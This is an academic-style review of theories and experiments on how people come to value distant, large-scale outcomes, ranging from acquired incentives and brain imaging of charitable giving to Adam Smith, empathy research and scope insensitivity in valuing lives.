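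### When a means becomes an end

Every learned desire may really be a means to an innate reward. The girl might support famine relief only because it leads to the pleasant picture, as someone might value a banknote only for what it buys. All sides can agree that many learned values began with innate rewards, but they disagree about whether those values still depend on the rewards.

Rigoli distinguishes innate incentives, which are outcomes that matter by evolutionary design, from acquired incentives, which matter only after learning. He treats an acquired incentive as an end, meaning that the person values it for itself and not for what it leads to. His account covers what Berridge and Robinson call "wanting" and leaves aside whether the person enjoys the outcome.

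To test whether an animal values a cue as an end, experimenters can make the reward that followed it unappealing and see whether the animal still works for the cue. Parkinson and colleagues did this in 2005. They first taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water. They then put the rats off the sugar water by giving it to them together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, and the rats still pressed it. Since the sugar no longer appealed to them, the rats seemed to want the cue itself.

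In an experiment Rescorla published in 1980, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the cue, with no food in this second stage. After the food lost its value, they stopped reacting to the cue but still reacted to the tone, so the more remote signal depended less on the food. If human values behave similarly, a concern many steps away from any inborn reward could depend on it less than a child's fondness for the sound of an ice-cream van does. But the experiment measured only whether the animals reacted to the tone. Rigoli notes that nobody has checked whether an animal will work to obtain such a tone once the food is worthless.

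Rigoli suggests that evolution lets animals pursue useless cues because this saves computation. A hunter could not trace every choice through to the next meal, just as a chess player cannot calculate every line to the end of the game. Treating a usually helpful thing as good in itself shortens the calculation, but wastes some effort when circumstances change.

Rigoli proposes a second route, which he calls imitative incentive learning, in which a person works out what someone else is after and comes to want it too. His best evidence is a 2008 study of children aged three to five. Rewarding correct answers with a plastic disc did not improve the children's performance at first, but it did after they had watched other children receive discs. Because the children had never experienced the disc together with any other reward, Rigoli concludes that they had come to want it for its own sake.

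That conclusion seems too strong. A child who sees others collecting discs may guess that the discs are good for something, or that the adults hand them out as a sign of approval, without having experienced either. The study had no test like the one with the spoiled sugar, which could have shown whether the children would still want discs after learning that they led to nothing. Still, imitation would be an important way for large-scale outcomes to acquire value, since few people have experienced rewards connected with the far future but many have met or read someone who cares about it.

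There is less evidence for more abstract outcomes. Experimenters have established acquired incentives with lights, tones and pictures. Rigoli thinks that people might acquire abstract incentives by generalising. Someone whose family and friends praise her for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents may infer that she values respect for tradition, and then pursue it in situations that none of them had in mind. Similarly, someone who has learned to value saving water, planting trees and keeping the peace might conclude that she cares about future generations. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative. He also points out that researchers have yet to show that people come to value a thing for itself merely because someone tells them to pursue it, and most people know of the distant future only from what others tell them.

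Acquired incentives can fade, as the numbers for the girl did when her reward stopped. But long-term studies that Rigoli cites suggest that people form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. Either something such as other people's approval keeps rewarding those values throughout adult life, or the brain does not store them as ordinary predictions of reward, but the studies do not show which.

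### Goals that produce their own rewards

A different answer is that the goal comes first and the reward follows from it. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that there are no points in the natural world as there are in a video game. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and the animal has to determine what it is worth. They call this the reward paradox. An old idea about the body is that an animal has a target for variables such as temperature or hydration and acts to get closer to it. To solve the paradox, Juechems and Summerfield extend this idea to all human goals.

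If δ is the distance between the present state and the desired one, the reward for a step is the distance before it minus the distance after it:

reward = δ(before) − δ(after)

If a campaigner wants 100 villages to have clean water and believes that 40 have it, she is 60 villages from her goal. When she learns that five more have wells, the distance falls to 55, and the reward is the reduction of 5. The formula does not require anyone to have experienced the goal. She could also have a target for the sea level in 2300 and be rewarded whenever the forecast moved closer to it. This avoids the difficulty with the temporal-difference rule because she receives rewards during her lifetime, even though the outcome occurs after her death.

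But the theory does not explain how she came to have the target. This is not a problem for thirst. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defines primary reward as an outcome's approximate ability to restore the body's internal balance, and it is safe to assume that genes set the targets for that balance. But genes presumably do not set a target for becoming a lawyer. If people chose such goals for their rewards, the explanation would be circular, because the rewards are supposed to come from the goals. Juechems and Summerfield say they do not know how people arrive at their goals, but they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary and influenced by friends and advertising.

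*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* takes an intermediate position, holding that all goals ultimately rest on expectations about the body but can direct behaviour independently of bodily needs. For example, wanting to go to a fancy restaurant is related to hunger, but people look for restaurants even when they are not hungry. By the same reasoning, an interest in the distant future could be connected to bodily needs through a long history but no longer depend on them.

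Several experiments have tested whether an arbitrary goal can act as a reward. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) replaced the ordinary rewards in a learning task with pictures that participants had never seen before. The participants still learned, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine. People who learned well from these goals also tended to do well on a separate test of executive function, the ability to hold an aim in mind and act on it. The result suggests that an idea can start to produce reward signals within minutes, without the many pairings with a reward that a rat needs.

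*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reaches a similar conclusion from behavioural data alone. Its model combines the size of each outcome with an all-or-nothing reward for reaching the goal. The model explained three earlier data sets, with 935 participants in total, as well as the standard explanation did, and it explained a new experiment better.

Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *When 0 is good*, tested a goal that was harder to accept. In an online task, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, and on some blocks the experimenters told them to aim for 0 points instead of 1. The 90 people included in the analysis averaged 83 per cent correct when aiming for 1 point and 77 per cent when aiming for 0. By the tenth presentation of each picture, they chose correctly 94 per cent of the time in the easy version of the 0-point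 task and 85 per cent in the hard version. People can evidently pursue a goal that looks like failure, though somewhat less efficiently.

However, the model that best fitted their choices had no reinforcement-learning component, which would have gradually adjusted the value of each response as results came in. It combined a working memory, which quickly stored which responses had reached the goal but also forgot them, with a habit of repeating earlier responses regardless of their results. So people may learn to reach 0 points largely by remembering what worked. Pan and colleagues did not scan brains, so their finding does not directly contradict the evidence from dopamine signals. But it suggests that success at such a task is not enough to show that reaching the goal acts as a reward in learning, as juice did for the monkeys.

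None of these tasks shows that participants valued the goals for their own sake, a point Rigoli makes about laboratory goals in general. Someone who follows instructions to read words while ignoring their colours may be doing it to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. Presumably few participants still wanted 0 points after the session ended. By contrast, a person who devotes her career to the climate pursues that goal for decades without an experimenter watching. But there is no equivalent of the lithium chloride experiment for her. Such an experiment would have to remove every inborn reward she gets from the work, including her colleagues' company and approval, and test whether she carried on.

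The rat experiments make it hard to maintain that every learned incentive remains only a means to something else. Abstract human goals seem likely to become ends in the same way, given how readily people take up goals of almost any kind, but the direct evidence concerns cues that an animal can see or hear.

### Two sources of value in one decision

Even if a distant outcome is an end for someone, it has to compete with sweets and warm rooms. Letrouit (2023), in *The economics of innate rewards*, models the competition as a weighted average. One part of a person's valuation is "model-free", which means that it comes from past rewards without any thought about consequences. The other is "model-based" and comes from a world-model together with the person's standards, which may include moral values and other people's welfare. The model-based part can also train the model-free part. Putting these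 together gives

decision utility = αβR + (1 − αβ)V

Here R is the innate reward from an action and V is the action's model-based value. The weight of the model-free part is α, which earlier stood for the learning rate, and β is the share of that part that comes from innate rewards.

Suppose a cheap flight has an innate reward of 10 for a traveler and a model-based value of −4 because of its emissions. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the utility is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so she books it. Stress and hunger raise α in experiments, so on a calmer day α might be 0.4. Her opinion of the climate is the same, but the utility is now 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2, and she stays at home.

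Letrouit uses this to explain why people's stated preferences differ from their behaviour. Someone who fills in a questionnaire is not looking at the flight offer and is probably neither hungry nor stressed, so she relies more on her model-based values. Her survey answer about the year 2300 may be sincere but not predict much about what she buys. The paper cites three laboratory studies that put the weight of model-based valuation at 39, 58 and 83 per cent, so it is uncertain how well such answers predict behaviour.

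The formula assumes what Rigoli tries to show. V can rest on moral values as well as on pleasure, but the paper deliberately does not model where those values come from. On Byrnes's account, the values that a planner uses are the product of a lifetime of rewards, so the division into two parts does not mean that one is innate and the other is free of reward.

### Brain imaging of charitable giving

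If good causes can acquire value through the same system as food and money, brain areas that respond to reward should also respond when people give to charity. Three studies found that they do, using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

In *Human fronto-mesolimbic networks guide decisions about charitable donation* (2006), Jorge Moll and colleagues scanned 19 people as they decided whether to support or oppose real charities. Some decisions cost participants part of a sum of up to $128, and others were free. The midbrain's dopamine area and the striatum became more active both when participants received money and when they donated. An area low in the front of the brain, which the team associated with social attachment, responded more to donating than to receiving.

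In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (2007), William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart gave $100 each to 19 women and scanned their brains while some of the money went to a local food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and others were voluntary. Activity in the striatum rose even for the compulsory transfers, and rose more for the voluntary ones. The women whose brains responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own gave more often when they had the choice.

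Economists distinguish pure altruism, in which a donor cares how much money the charity has regardless of who gives it, from "warm glow", the satisfaction of being the one who gives. The response to compulsory transfers fits pure altruism, since the women could take no credit for a tax. The extra response to voluntary transfers fits warm glow.

In the third study, *Value computations in ventral medial prefrontal cortex during charitable decision making* (2010), Todd Hare and colleagues had about twenty people decide how much to give to each of a series of charities. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rose with the value they placed on the donation. Roughly the same area tracks the value of simpler rewards when people choose between them. Its activity was also linked to activity in areas involved in thinking about other people, which may supply some of the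 information used in the valuation.

All three samples were small. The results fit the idea that the brain values donations and ordinary rewards with some of the same machinery, but they are much weaker evidence of what donors want. Activity in these areas may not even reflect reward. In most studies of choice, the most rewarding option is also the one that the experimenters ask for. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated reward from the experimenters' request by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Both the choices and the brain activity mainly followed how well an option fitted the task, and signals of expected reward were separate. A donor's brain may therefore respond because a donation achieves what she is trying to do, whatever that is. This criticism applies less to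 the food bank's compulsory transfers, because the women had nothing to choose.

Even a perfect measurement of reward would not identify what a person values. A prediction error is a single quantity, and after training, a light can produce the same burst of dopamine as juice. Activity in the striatum could rise because a woman wants hungry people to eat, because she enjoys imagining them eating, or because she hopes the experimenters think well of her. In each case something has turned out better than she expected, and the scan would look the same. The response also depends on the message on her screen, not on whether the food bank receives the money. If the experimenters had lied and kept the money, the scans would have been identical.

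## Sympathy and approval as sources of concern for distant outcomes

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagined how a humane man in Europe would respond to news that an earthquake had swallowed China. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps consider the effects on European trade, and then return to his business or pleasure. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the ruin of a hundred million people, provided he had never seen them. Harper's reprinted the passage as *Adam Smith on the Nature of Human Virtue* (2008).

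Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answers that the world has never produced a villain who could consider it. The man would choose to save China even though losing his finger would upset him more. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this choice. He attributes it to a stronger motive, conscience, which he pictures as an impartial spectator inside us who sees us as only one of the multitude. He also calls this motive the love of what is "honourable and noble" in our own characters, and expressly denies that it is the love of mankind. He therefore agrees with Hume that the love of mankind is weak, but he identifies another motive that can lead people to some of the same choices.

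According to Smith, we acquire this spectator from other people. Someone who grew up alone could not judge his own character, just as he could not see his own face without a mirror. Among other people, he sees from their expressions what they think of him, and he learns to look at himself as they would. Eventually he can do this without an actual observer. Smith points out that men have thrown away their lives for fame they would never enjoy, because they could already imagine the applause. People alive today can likewise imagine being thanked by the people of 2300, even though they won't live to receive those thanks.

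Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and Loveliness* discusses a passage in which Smith says that we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Praise for something we did not do gives little satisfaction, because it belongs to somebody else.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

A modern theory by Byrnes covers both the weak motive and the strong one. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) places social instincts among the innate drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2* (both 2025) develop the idea that a single innate circuit responds to how another person seems to feel. When Alice thinks about Zoe, the reward Alice gets depends on whether her brain treats Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and on whether Zoe is also thinking about Alice.

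| | Zoe is not thinking about Alice | Zoe is thinking about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: Alice feels good if Zoe is happy and bad if Zoe suffers | Approval Reward: Alice feels good if Zoe likes her or what she is doing, and bad if Zoe does not |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: Alice feels good if Zoe suffers | Provocation Reward: Alice wants to pick a fight |

The circuit also responds more strongly when thinking of Zoe raises Alice's physiological arousal, which roughly tracks how important Zoe seems to her. The people who influence Alice most are therefore those she likes and those she looks up to, whom Byrnes calls "friends and idols".

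These rewards could not explain much concern for distant people if they required a face in view. Byrnes uses spiders to explain how a thought can trigger an inborn reaction. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in front of the eyes, but not one that directly detects the belief that a spider is behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, Alice could fix that by closing her eyes, and she would eventually learn not to worry about spiders she could not see. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors also feed into the inborn circuit, so the thought of a hidden spider produces a real punishment signal. He thinks a similar predictor responds to thoughts of people, which would let Alice feel Sympathy Reward just from believing that a friend abroad is happy.

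The belief that people in 2300 will go hungry could trigger sympathy by the same route, but Alice can easily avoid the reaction. Sympathy Reward is weak or absent when she is not paying attention to someone, does not really picture him as a person, sees him as unimportant or an enemy, or feels that he is doing fine. Because other people's suffering is unpleasant to think about, she has a motive to bring about one of these conditions, most simply by thinking about something else. Smith's sleeper can avoid sympathy with little effort because he has never seen the victims and they mean little to him.

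Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people do so partly out of anxiety and love, and partly because they enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate people whom others admire. Sympathy may have more effect on large-scale concern when it works through moral principles. Byrnes thinks that people endorse a principle such as preventing the suffering of all sentient beings because the thought of it feels good, largely due to the rewards of sympathy and approval. Once someone accepts the principle, it applies even to people she would never have pictured.

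Approval Reward is strongest when Alice and Zoe are paying attention to each other, but it too extends to situations where Zoe is absent and Alice imagines what she would think. This reward is much weaker than the reward from actually impressing Zoe, but it is available at any moment. Byrnes guesses that some people think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he identifies the resulting feeling with pride. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he has an urge to reread it. He eventually decided that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. Byrnes's account resembles Smith's inner spectator, but adds a reward signal and a probable location in the brain.

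### The first step of a long plan

Byrnes applies the theory to long-term plans in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), an essay mainly about clashes between human intuitions and theories of AI. His example is an 18-year-old who decides to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. The temporal-difference rule does not explain this choice. If γ were 0.99 per day, a reward 15 years away would count about a trillionth of a trillionth as much as the same reward today. A γ much closer to 1 would not explain the choice either, because the student has never been a doctor.

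A planner with a world-model can assign a value to becoming a doctor without having been one, but something must still make the plan attractive now. Byrnes claims that this is almost always an immediate Approval Reward. A student who plans to become a doctor gets this reward because friends and family are impressed by the plan, or because the student imagines that they would be. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is likewise proud of saving from the start, and that this pride outweighs the unpleasantness, even though she may seem to be putting up with it for a later benefit.

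If he is right, the distance of the result makes surprisingly little difference. A woman who decides to work on sea defences for the year 2300 can tell her friends the same evening, and they will admire her no less than if the result were 15 years away. She doesn't need to find out whether the defences worked, or even expect to.

Byrnes's other example is earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job to give the money to charity. He says most people who hear of such a plan assume the person is lying and wants the job for its perks and status. They are used to people getting some approval for the first step of a plan, and they cannot see where that approval would come from here. He adds that the practice has become more common over the past decade, probably because a community now admires it.

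The growth of earning to give fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that more people heard the argument for it. The first people to do it are harder for him to explain because they had no such community. But he also says some people are unusually willing to act on long-term consequences, and the pioneers may have been among them.

### Force from the circuit, content from culture

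On this account, a person can work toward a large-scale outcome because the people she admires would admire her for doing so. An inborn circuit motivates her, but her culture mostly determines what it motivates her to do. The same circuit can reward honesty, skateboarding or wearing baggy jeans, and concern for the far future would be another of the many things it can reward. Thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds, so even within one town the circuit can give people very different goals.

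Approval may also affect which desires a person regards as really her own. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire walkers and look down on readers, she will think of walking as what she wants and reading as a bad habit that gets in the way, and the reverse if they admire readers. Similarly, a traveler whose friends admire concern for the climate may describe that concern as one of her values and a cheap flight as a temptation, though both the concern and the desire to fly come from inborn rewards.

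*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports the cultural half of the account by arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that this starts the spread of norms. But people cannot get approval for a concern that nobody yet approves of. A reader of *Social drives 2* raised a similar problem about punishing people who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if observers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with those who thwart them, for instance when two sisters want different dinners. In his account, such anger can win approval only after everyone has learned to recognise it as a sign of what a person cares about.

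Somebody had to care about the far future, or be persuaded to, before anyone could be admired for caring about it. That initial concern may have come from sympathy extended by a moral principle. MacAskill's comparison of distance in time with distance in space, for example, should appeal most to people who already accept that strangers on other continents matter.

Much of Byrnes's theory is hypothesis. It is common knowledge that people like approval and imagine what others think of them, but nobody has identified the groups of neurons he proposes, which he expects to be among hundreds of small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain compassion, blame-avoidance and norm-following, but admits there could as easily have been two, three or seven circuits. The claim that Approval Reward drives nearly all long-term plans rests on everyday examples,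 not experiments.

People may also learn to find others' feelings rewarding. USC Dornsife reports a study in *Psychological Science* in which participants came to care more about a person whose joy was linked to a reward for themselves, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. A baby whose parents smile while they feed her might learn to value smiles in this way. Byrnes argues that a learned desire soon disappears if it stops predicting reward, so lasting sympathy needs an inborn source. The study is some evidence against this, though the effect may not last for decades.

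In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes rejects the dominant view that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes that cultural evolution explains norms better. Her argument applies less directly to Byrnes's circuit, because it responds to other people's feelings and contains no rules.

### Batson's experiments on empathy

The psychologist Daniel Batson gives sympathy a much larger role. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that a tender feeling for someone in need produces a desire to help that person for her own sake. The egoistic alternative is that watching suffering upsets people, and they help to stop being upset. Batson's experiments test this alternative. Leaving would stop the upset just as well, so if the egoistic explanation is right, people who feel empathy should help less when it is easy to leave.

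In the first of these studies, published in 1981, participants watched a woman called Elaine receive what they believed were electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. The experimenters told some participants that Elaine was similar to them, to increase their empathy, and told others that she was different. They also varied how easily participants could leave if they refused to help. Among those who could leave easily, 18 per cent of the low-empathy group offered to swap with Elaine, compared with 91 per cent of the high-empathy group, according to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023). In 1982, Toi and Batson used a similar design with a student called Carol, who had missed lectures after a car accident and needed help to catch up. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments of this type. In all of them, people with little empathy helped less when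 escape was easy, as the egoistic explanation predicts.

The 91 per cent is strong evidence against the view that people help only to end their own distress, but weaker evidence against an explanation based on approval. A participant who walks away no longer sees Elaine being shocked, but she can still imagine what a friend would think of her, and she may expect that thought to feel worse the more she sympathises with Elaine. Batson's group later tested explanations of this kind and argued that the results still favoured altruism. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) also objected that someone who feels close to a victim may see part of herself in the victim, so helping is not entirely selfless. Telling participants that Elaine was like them could easily have had this effect.

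A reward can shape what someone wants without being the thing she wants, as with the donors in the brain scanner. One commenter on *Not for the sake of selfishness alone*, an essay about Batson's work, suggested giving up talk of desires altogether. In the commenter's view, seeing pain is punishing and helping is rewarding, so the question is why helping is rewarding. That is a reasonable question about the origin of the behaviour, but answering it would not settle Batson's question of what the helper wants.

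It is unclear how far Batson's results extend to distant outcomes, because Elaine was one person whom participants could see. Batson argues in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), an article for the National Humanities Center, that empathic concern probably evolved from parental care, which humans can extend to strangers and even to pets. This may be why campaigners often describe future people as children and grandchildren. But the feeling responds to the child a person pictures, and psychologists have found that a single identifiable victim can move people more than a large number of victims.

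### Reputation and signalling

A more cynical explanation is that people express concern for distant outcomes to improve their reputations. Someone visibly moved by suffering looks like a good ally because she seems likely to help her friends. The far future suits such displays of sympathy because nobody will be able to check what she achieved. According to Byrnes, people may blame someone who deals calmly with another person's suffering and then leaves, even if she did some good, but they give credit to someone who sobs on live television that she wishes she could do more. If reputation were the whole motive, people should choose conspicuous devotion over effective help whenever the two conflict.

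Signalling could explain why humans evolved Approval Reward even if nobody consciously wants to signal. Ancestors who enjoyed approval may have gained allies, just as ancestors who enjoyed sweet fruit stored fat. Byrnes disagrees with a stronger claim, that people want prestige itself and treat everything else as a means to it. In his example, Alice has good news for Zoe. On the prestige theory, Alice looks forward to telling her because Zoe will think more highly of her afterwards. Byrnes thinks Alice likes the prospect of Zoe being happy with the news. He admits that both theories predict more or less the same behaviour.

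Secret actions are more informative because people who care about the future purely as a calculated way to gain prestige have no reason to make a sacrifice that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to have some effect even then, much as a person can feel anxious sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider. But he also expects people to break norms more often when they are sure they will get away with it. His theory therefore predicts that secret generosity exists but is less common than public generosity. Sympathy, or a principle the person had come to value for its own sake, would more easily explain a large secret sacrifice kept up for decades.

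The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that if all motives are selfish, a society can only get people to help others by giving them selfish reasons. Such a society would have to keep honouring people who work to benefit those alive in 2300, because most of them would quit if the honours ended.

### Progress without approval

The medical student may not need anyone's admiration. On Juechems and Summerfield's theory, passing chemistry would be rewarding just because it brings her closer to being a doctor. Similarly, someone who takes up exercise in old age may enjoy getting stronger even if nobody else is impressed. Byrnes's argument that something must reward the first step of a plan therefore doesn't show that the reward comes from approval.

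The experiment with unfamiliar pictures as goals does not settle this, because the participants may have been trying to please the experimenter. The progress theory also does not explain why the student chose medicine, and approval could well explain it. Many people probably take up a distant cause because others admire it, and then find progress rewarding in itself.

Telling these explanations apart would require cases in which progress and credit do not go together. Suppose the woman who works on sea defences learns that an invention she had no part in has made the coast safe until 2300. If she works out of sympathy or for the sake of progress, she should be delighted. If she works for approval, the news brings her no credit, and she may even be disappointed that her work is no longer needed. Or suppose her friends lose interest in the climate while the forecasts stay the same. Her effort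 should then decline if she works for approval, but not if she works for either of the other two reasons.

The food bank donation study was a small version of the first case. Approval alone can hardly explain why the women's brains responded to compulsory transfers, though it could explain why they responded more to voluntary ones.

A larger difficulty is that Byrnes uses imagined observers to explain so much. He says that people who think they are rebelling against norms are almost certainly following other norms, perhaps those of film characters or historical figures. If any admired person counts, whether living, dead or fictional, it is hard to think of behaviour that the theory could not explain. A fair test would have to establish whom people admire first, and then see whether their concern for the future changes when they come to admire someone else.

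### Psychopathy as a test

Psychopathy offers another test of these theories. According to Clearer Thinking's *What You Need to Know About Sociopaths*, "sociopathy", "psychopathy" and "antisocial personality disorder" usually refer to very similar collections of traits, and sociopaths tend to pursue their goals unrestrained by guilt or empathy. Byrnes suggests that low physiological arousal is the root cause of one common type. In his theory, arousal multiplies the strength of the circuit for sympathy and approval but not of most other drives, such as hunger. People with this condition should therefore want food and comfort as much as anyone, but take little pride in being admirable and rarely make sacrifices for distant strangers. If many of them quietly devoted their lives to protecting the climate 300 years from now, neither sympathy nor approval could be necessary for such concern.

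The evidence on psychopathy is consistent with this prediction but does not test it closely. Batson's theory and Byrnes's both predict that a lack of empathy and guilt would reduce concern for distant people. People with psychopathy are also often impulsive, which would interfere with any 15-year plan, selfish or not. Byrnes sees a more specific sign of weak Approval Reward in the "pity play", the tendency of sociopaths to appeal to other people's pity. He thinks this strategy is effective and has no downside for them, whereas most people would mind how it made them look.

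People with only one of the two motives would be more informative. A reader of *Social drives 2* described herself as having essentially no capacity for empathic concern but a very strong need to be liked. If that is accurate, it counts against the idea that one circuit and one multiplier produce both sympathy and approval. Byrnes thought she more likely had sympathetic feelings but did not notice them, since she is also autistic and has trouble identifying her emotions. She doubted this was the whole explanation, because she can notice her other strong emotions. On Byrnes's theory, someone like her could still become devoted to a distant cause if her friends admired it. On Batson's theory, she would lack the main unselfish motive for it. A single self-description cannot decide between the two theories. Researchers could instead compare a group of people like her with people who feel strong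 sympathy and care little what others think, and measure what each group gives up for future people in public and in secret.

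## How strength of preference changes with size and distance

People feel sympathy for someone they picture and want approval from admirers they imagine, and it isn't obvious how either motive would grow with the number of people affected. A woman who works on sea defences can picture one family in a flooded street, and the picture is much the same whether the flood threatens one city or ten. Her friends probably won't admire her ten times as much for protecting ten cities. If motives like these account for most of people's concern for large-scale outcomes, the strength of that concern should depend only weakly on the size of the outcome.

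### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known evidence comes from a lawsuit over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, in which Exxon faced claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. To put a price on such harm, economists use contingent valuation. They describe a programme that would prevent the harm and ask people how much they would pay for it. Exxon hired a team to test whether the answers were reliable.

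Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta how much they would pay for covers to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each person saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which put the number of birds saved at 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 a year. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

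A power law expresses how weak this response is:

offer = c × N^β

Here N is the number of birds and c is a constant. Doubling the number of birds doubles the offer if β is 1 and leaves it unchanged if β is 0. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by 10 per cent, so β = ln(1.1)/ln(100), or about 0.02. Doubling the number of birds therefore adds about 1.4 per cent to the offer. If offers had been proportional to the number of birds, the hundredfold increase would have raised the average from $80 to $8,000.

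The exponent of 0.02 may be too precise, because individual answers varied so much that the three averages did not differ significantly. The true exponent could be zero or somewhat higher than 0.02. When the team adjusted for age, hunting experience and similar factors, one statistical model gave averages of $59, $59 and $71, which imply an exponent of about 0.04. Another gave $81, $80 and $123, which imply about 0.09, but it fitted the data less well. Even under the second model, a hundredfold increase in birds raises the offer by only about half.

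Exxon had an interest in showing that such surveys are unreliable, but Desvousges recalls expecting the survey to pass so simple a test and being surprised by the result. A better objection comes from the economist Michael Hanemann, who pointed out that the questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of all the birds on the migration route. Respondents who paid attention to the percentages could have concluded that all three problems were small.

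The same team ran a second experiment, with 1,607 people, about a programme to limit the damage from oil spills. Some people read about a programme for small spills only, and others about a programme for all spills. People offered no more for the larger programme. The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with any dollar figure from these surveys, because people do not seem to have had a price in mind before they were asked. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34 per cent agreed, but only 3 per cent named $1,000 or more when people had to give their own figure.

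A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *scope insensitivity* thought the question was partly to blame. Suppose he would spend $100 to save 10 swans from a gruesome death. At that rate he should spend $1,000,000 to save 100,000 swans, but he doesn't have $1,000,000, and each further dollar means giving up something he values more. Limited budgets are a good reason not to expect an exponent of 1, but they don't explain an exponent near 0 well, since most people who offered $25 could presumably have found $35.

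He also suggested that people offer their fair share of what a solution would cost, which fits the flat offers better. The ponds need the same covers however many birds land in them, so a respondent might reasonably think that $25 from everyone would be enough. Her $25 would then be an estimate of her share of the bill, and we could learn little from it about how much she cares about the birds.

### Lives saved and lives at risk

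Human lives might be different, since most people would agree that each one matters equally. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small developing country, choosing which programmes to fund. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these only with a domestic programme for roads or jobs, on a scale from −6 to +6. On average, they slightly favoured the refugees when the camp was small (0.45) and the domestic programme when the camp was large (−0.20).

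When the researchers then asked the students directly, 44 per cent thought it better to save the 4,500 people in the smaller camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent chose the larger camp. A few worried that disease would spread again in a large camp, but most didn't give that reason.

In a second study, 162 students judged whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet 45 per cent of the need in a small camp and 2 per cent in a large one. The students would have sent it to the small camps 93 per cent of the time and to the large camps 59 per cent. The researchers call this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the way a candle makes a visible difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. They cite an earlier finding that the perceived size of a war grows as the number of deaths to the power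 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seems about twice as large. But the exponent was 0.99 when the same losses were presented as deaths per day, so it does not seem to be a fixed property of the mind.

The camp results have only partly replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both studies with 4,799 people in total. The plane study replicated twice. The study with 4,500 lives failed to replicate three times, and each time people preferred to help in the *larger* camp. One possible reason is that participants in the plane study saw the percentages, while those in the other study saw only the sizes of the camps, and a camp of 250,000 may have looked like the worse emergency. If so, people respond to proportions when they are given them, but they do not reliably value the same number of lives less when many others are also in danger.

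In all these cases the number of lives saved stayed the same. A more direct test is to ask how many lives a treatment must save to deserve funding. Fetherstonhaugh's team told 165 students that three institutes each wanted $10 million for a treatment, and that the diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65 per cent of the students set a higher minimum for the bigger diseases, with a median of 9,000 lives for the smallest disease and 100,000 for the largest. Another 28 per cent valued lives consistently, setting the same minimum for all three diseases. Their median was only 100 lives, which means they were willing to spend more per life than the first group.

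### One victim and many

A related claim is that a single known victim moves people more than a statistic does. This is hard to test because people may be responding to the information in a name and photograph. Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem in a laboratory study, *Helping a victim or helping the victim*. Participants gave more to compensate people who lost money if the losers had already been drawn at random than if they were about to be drawn, even though participants learned nothing about the losers in either case.

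Jenni and Loewenstein compared four possible causes of this identifiable-victim effect and concluded that the proportion of at-risk people who are saved matters most. Rescuing a child trapped in a well saves everyone at risk, while making a road safer saves a few people out of millions of drivers. On this account, the effect is another version of the preference for small camps.

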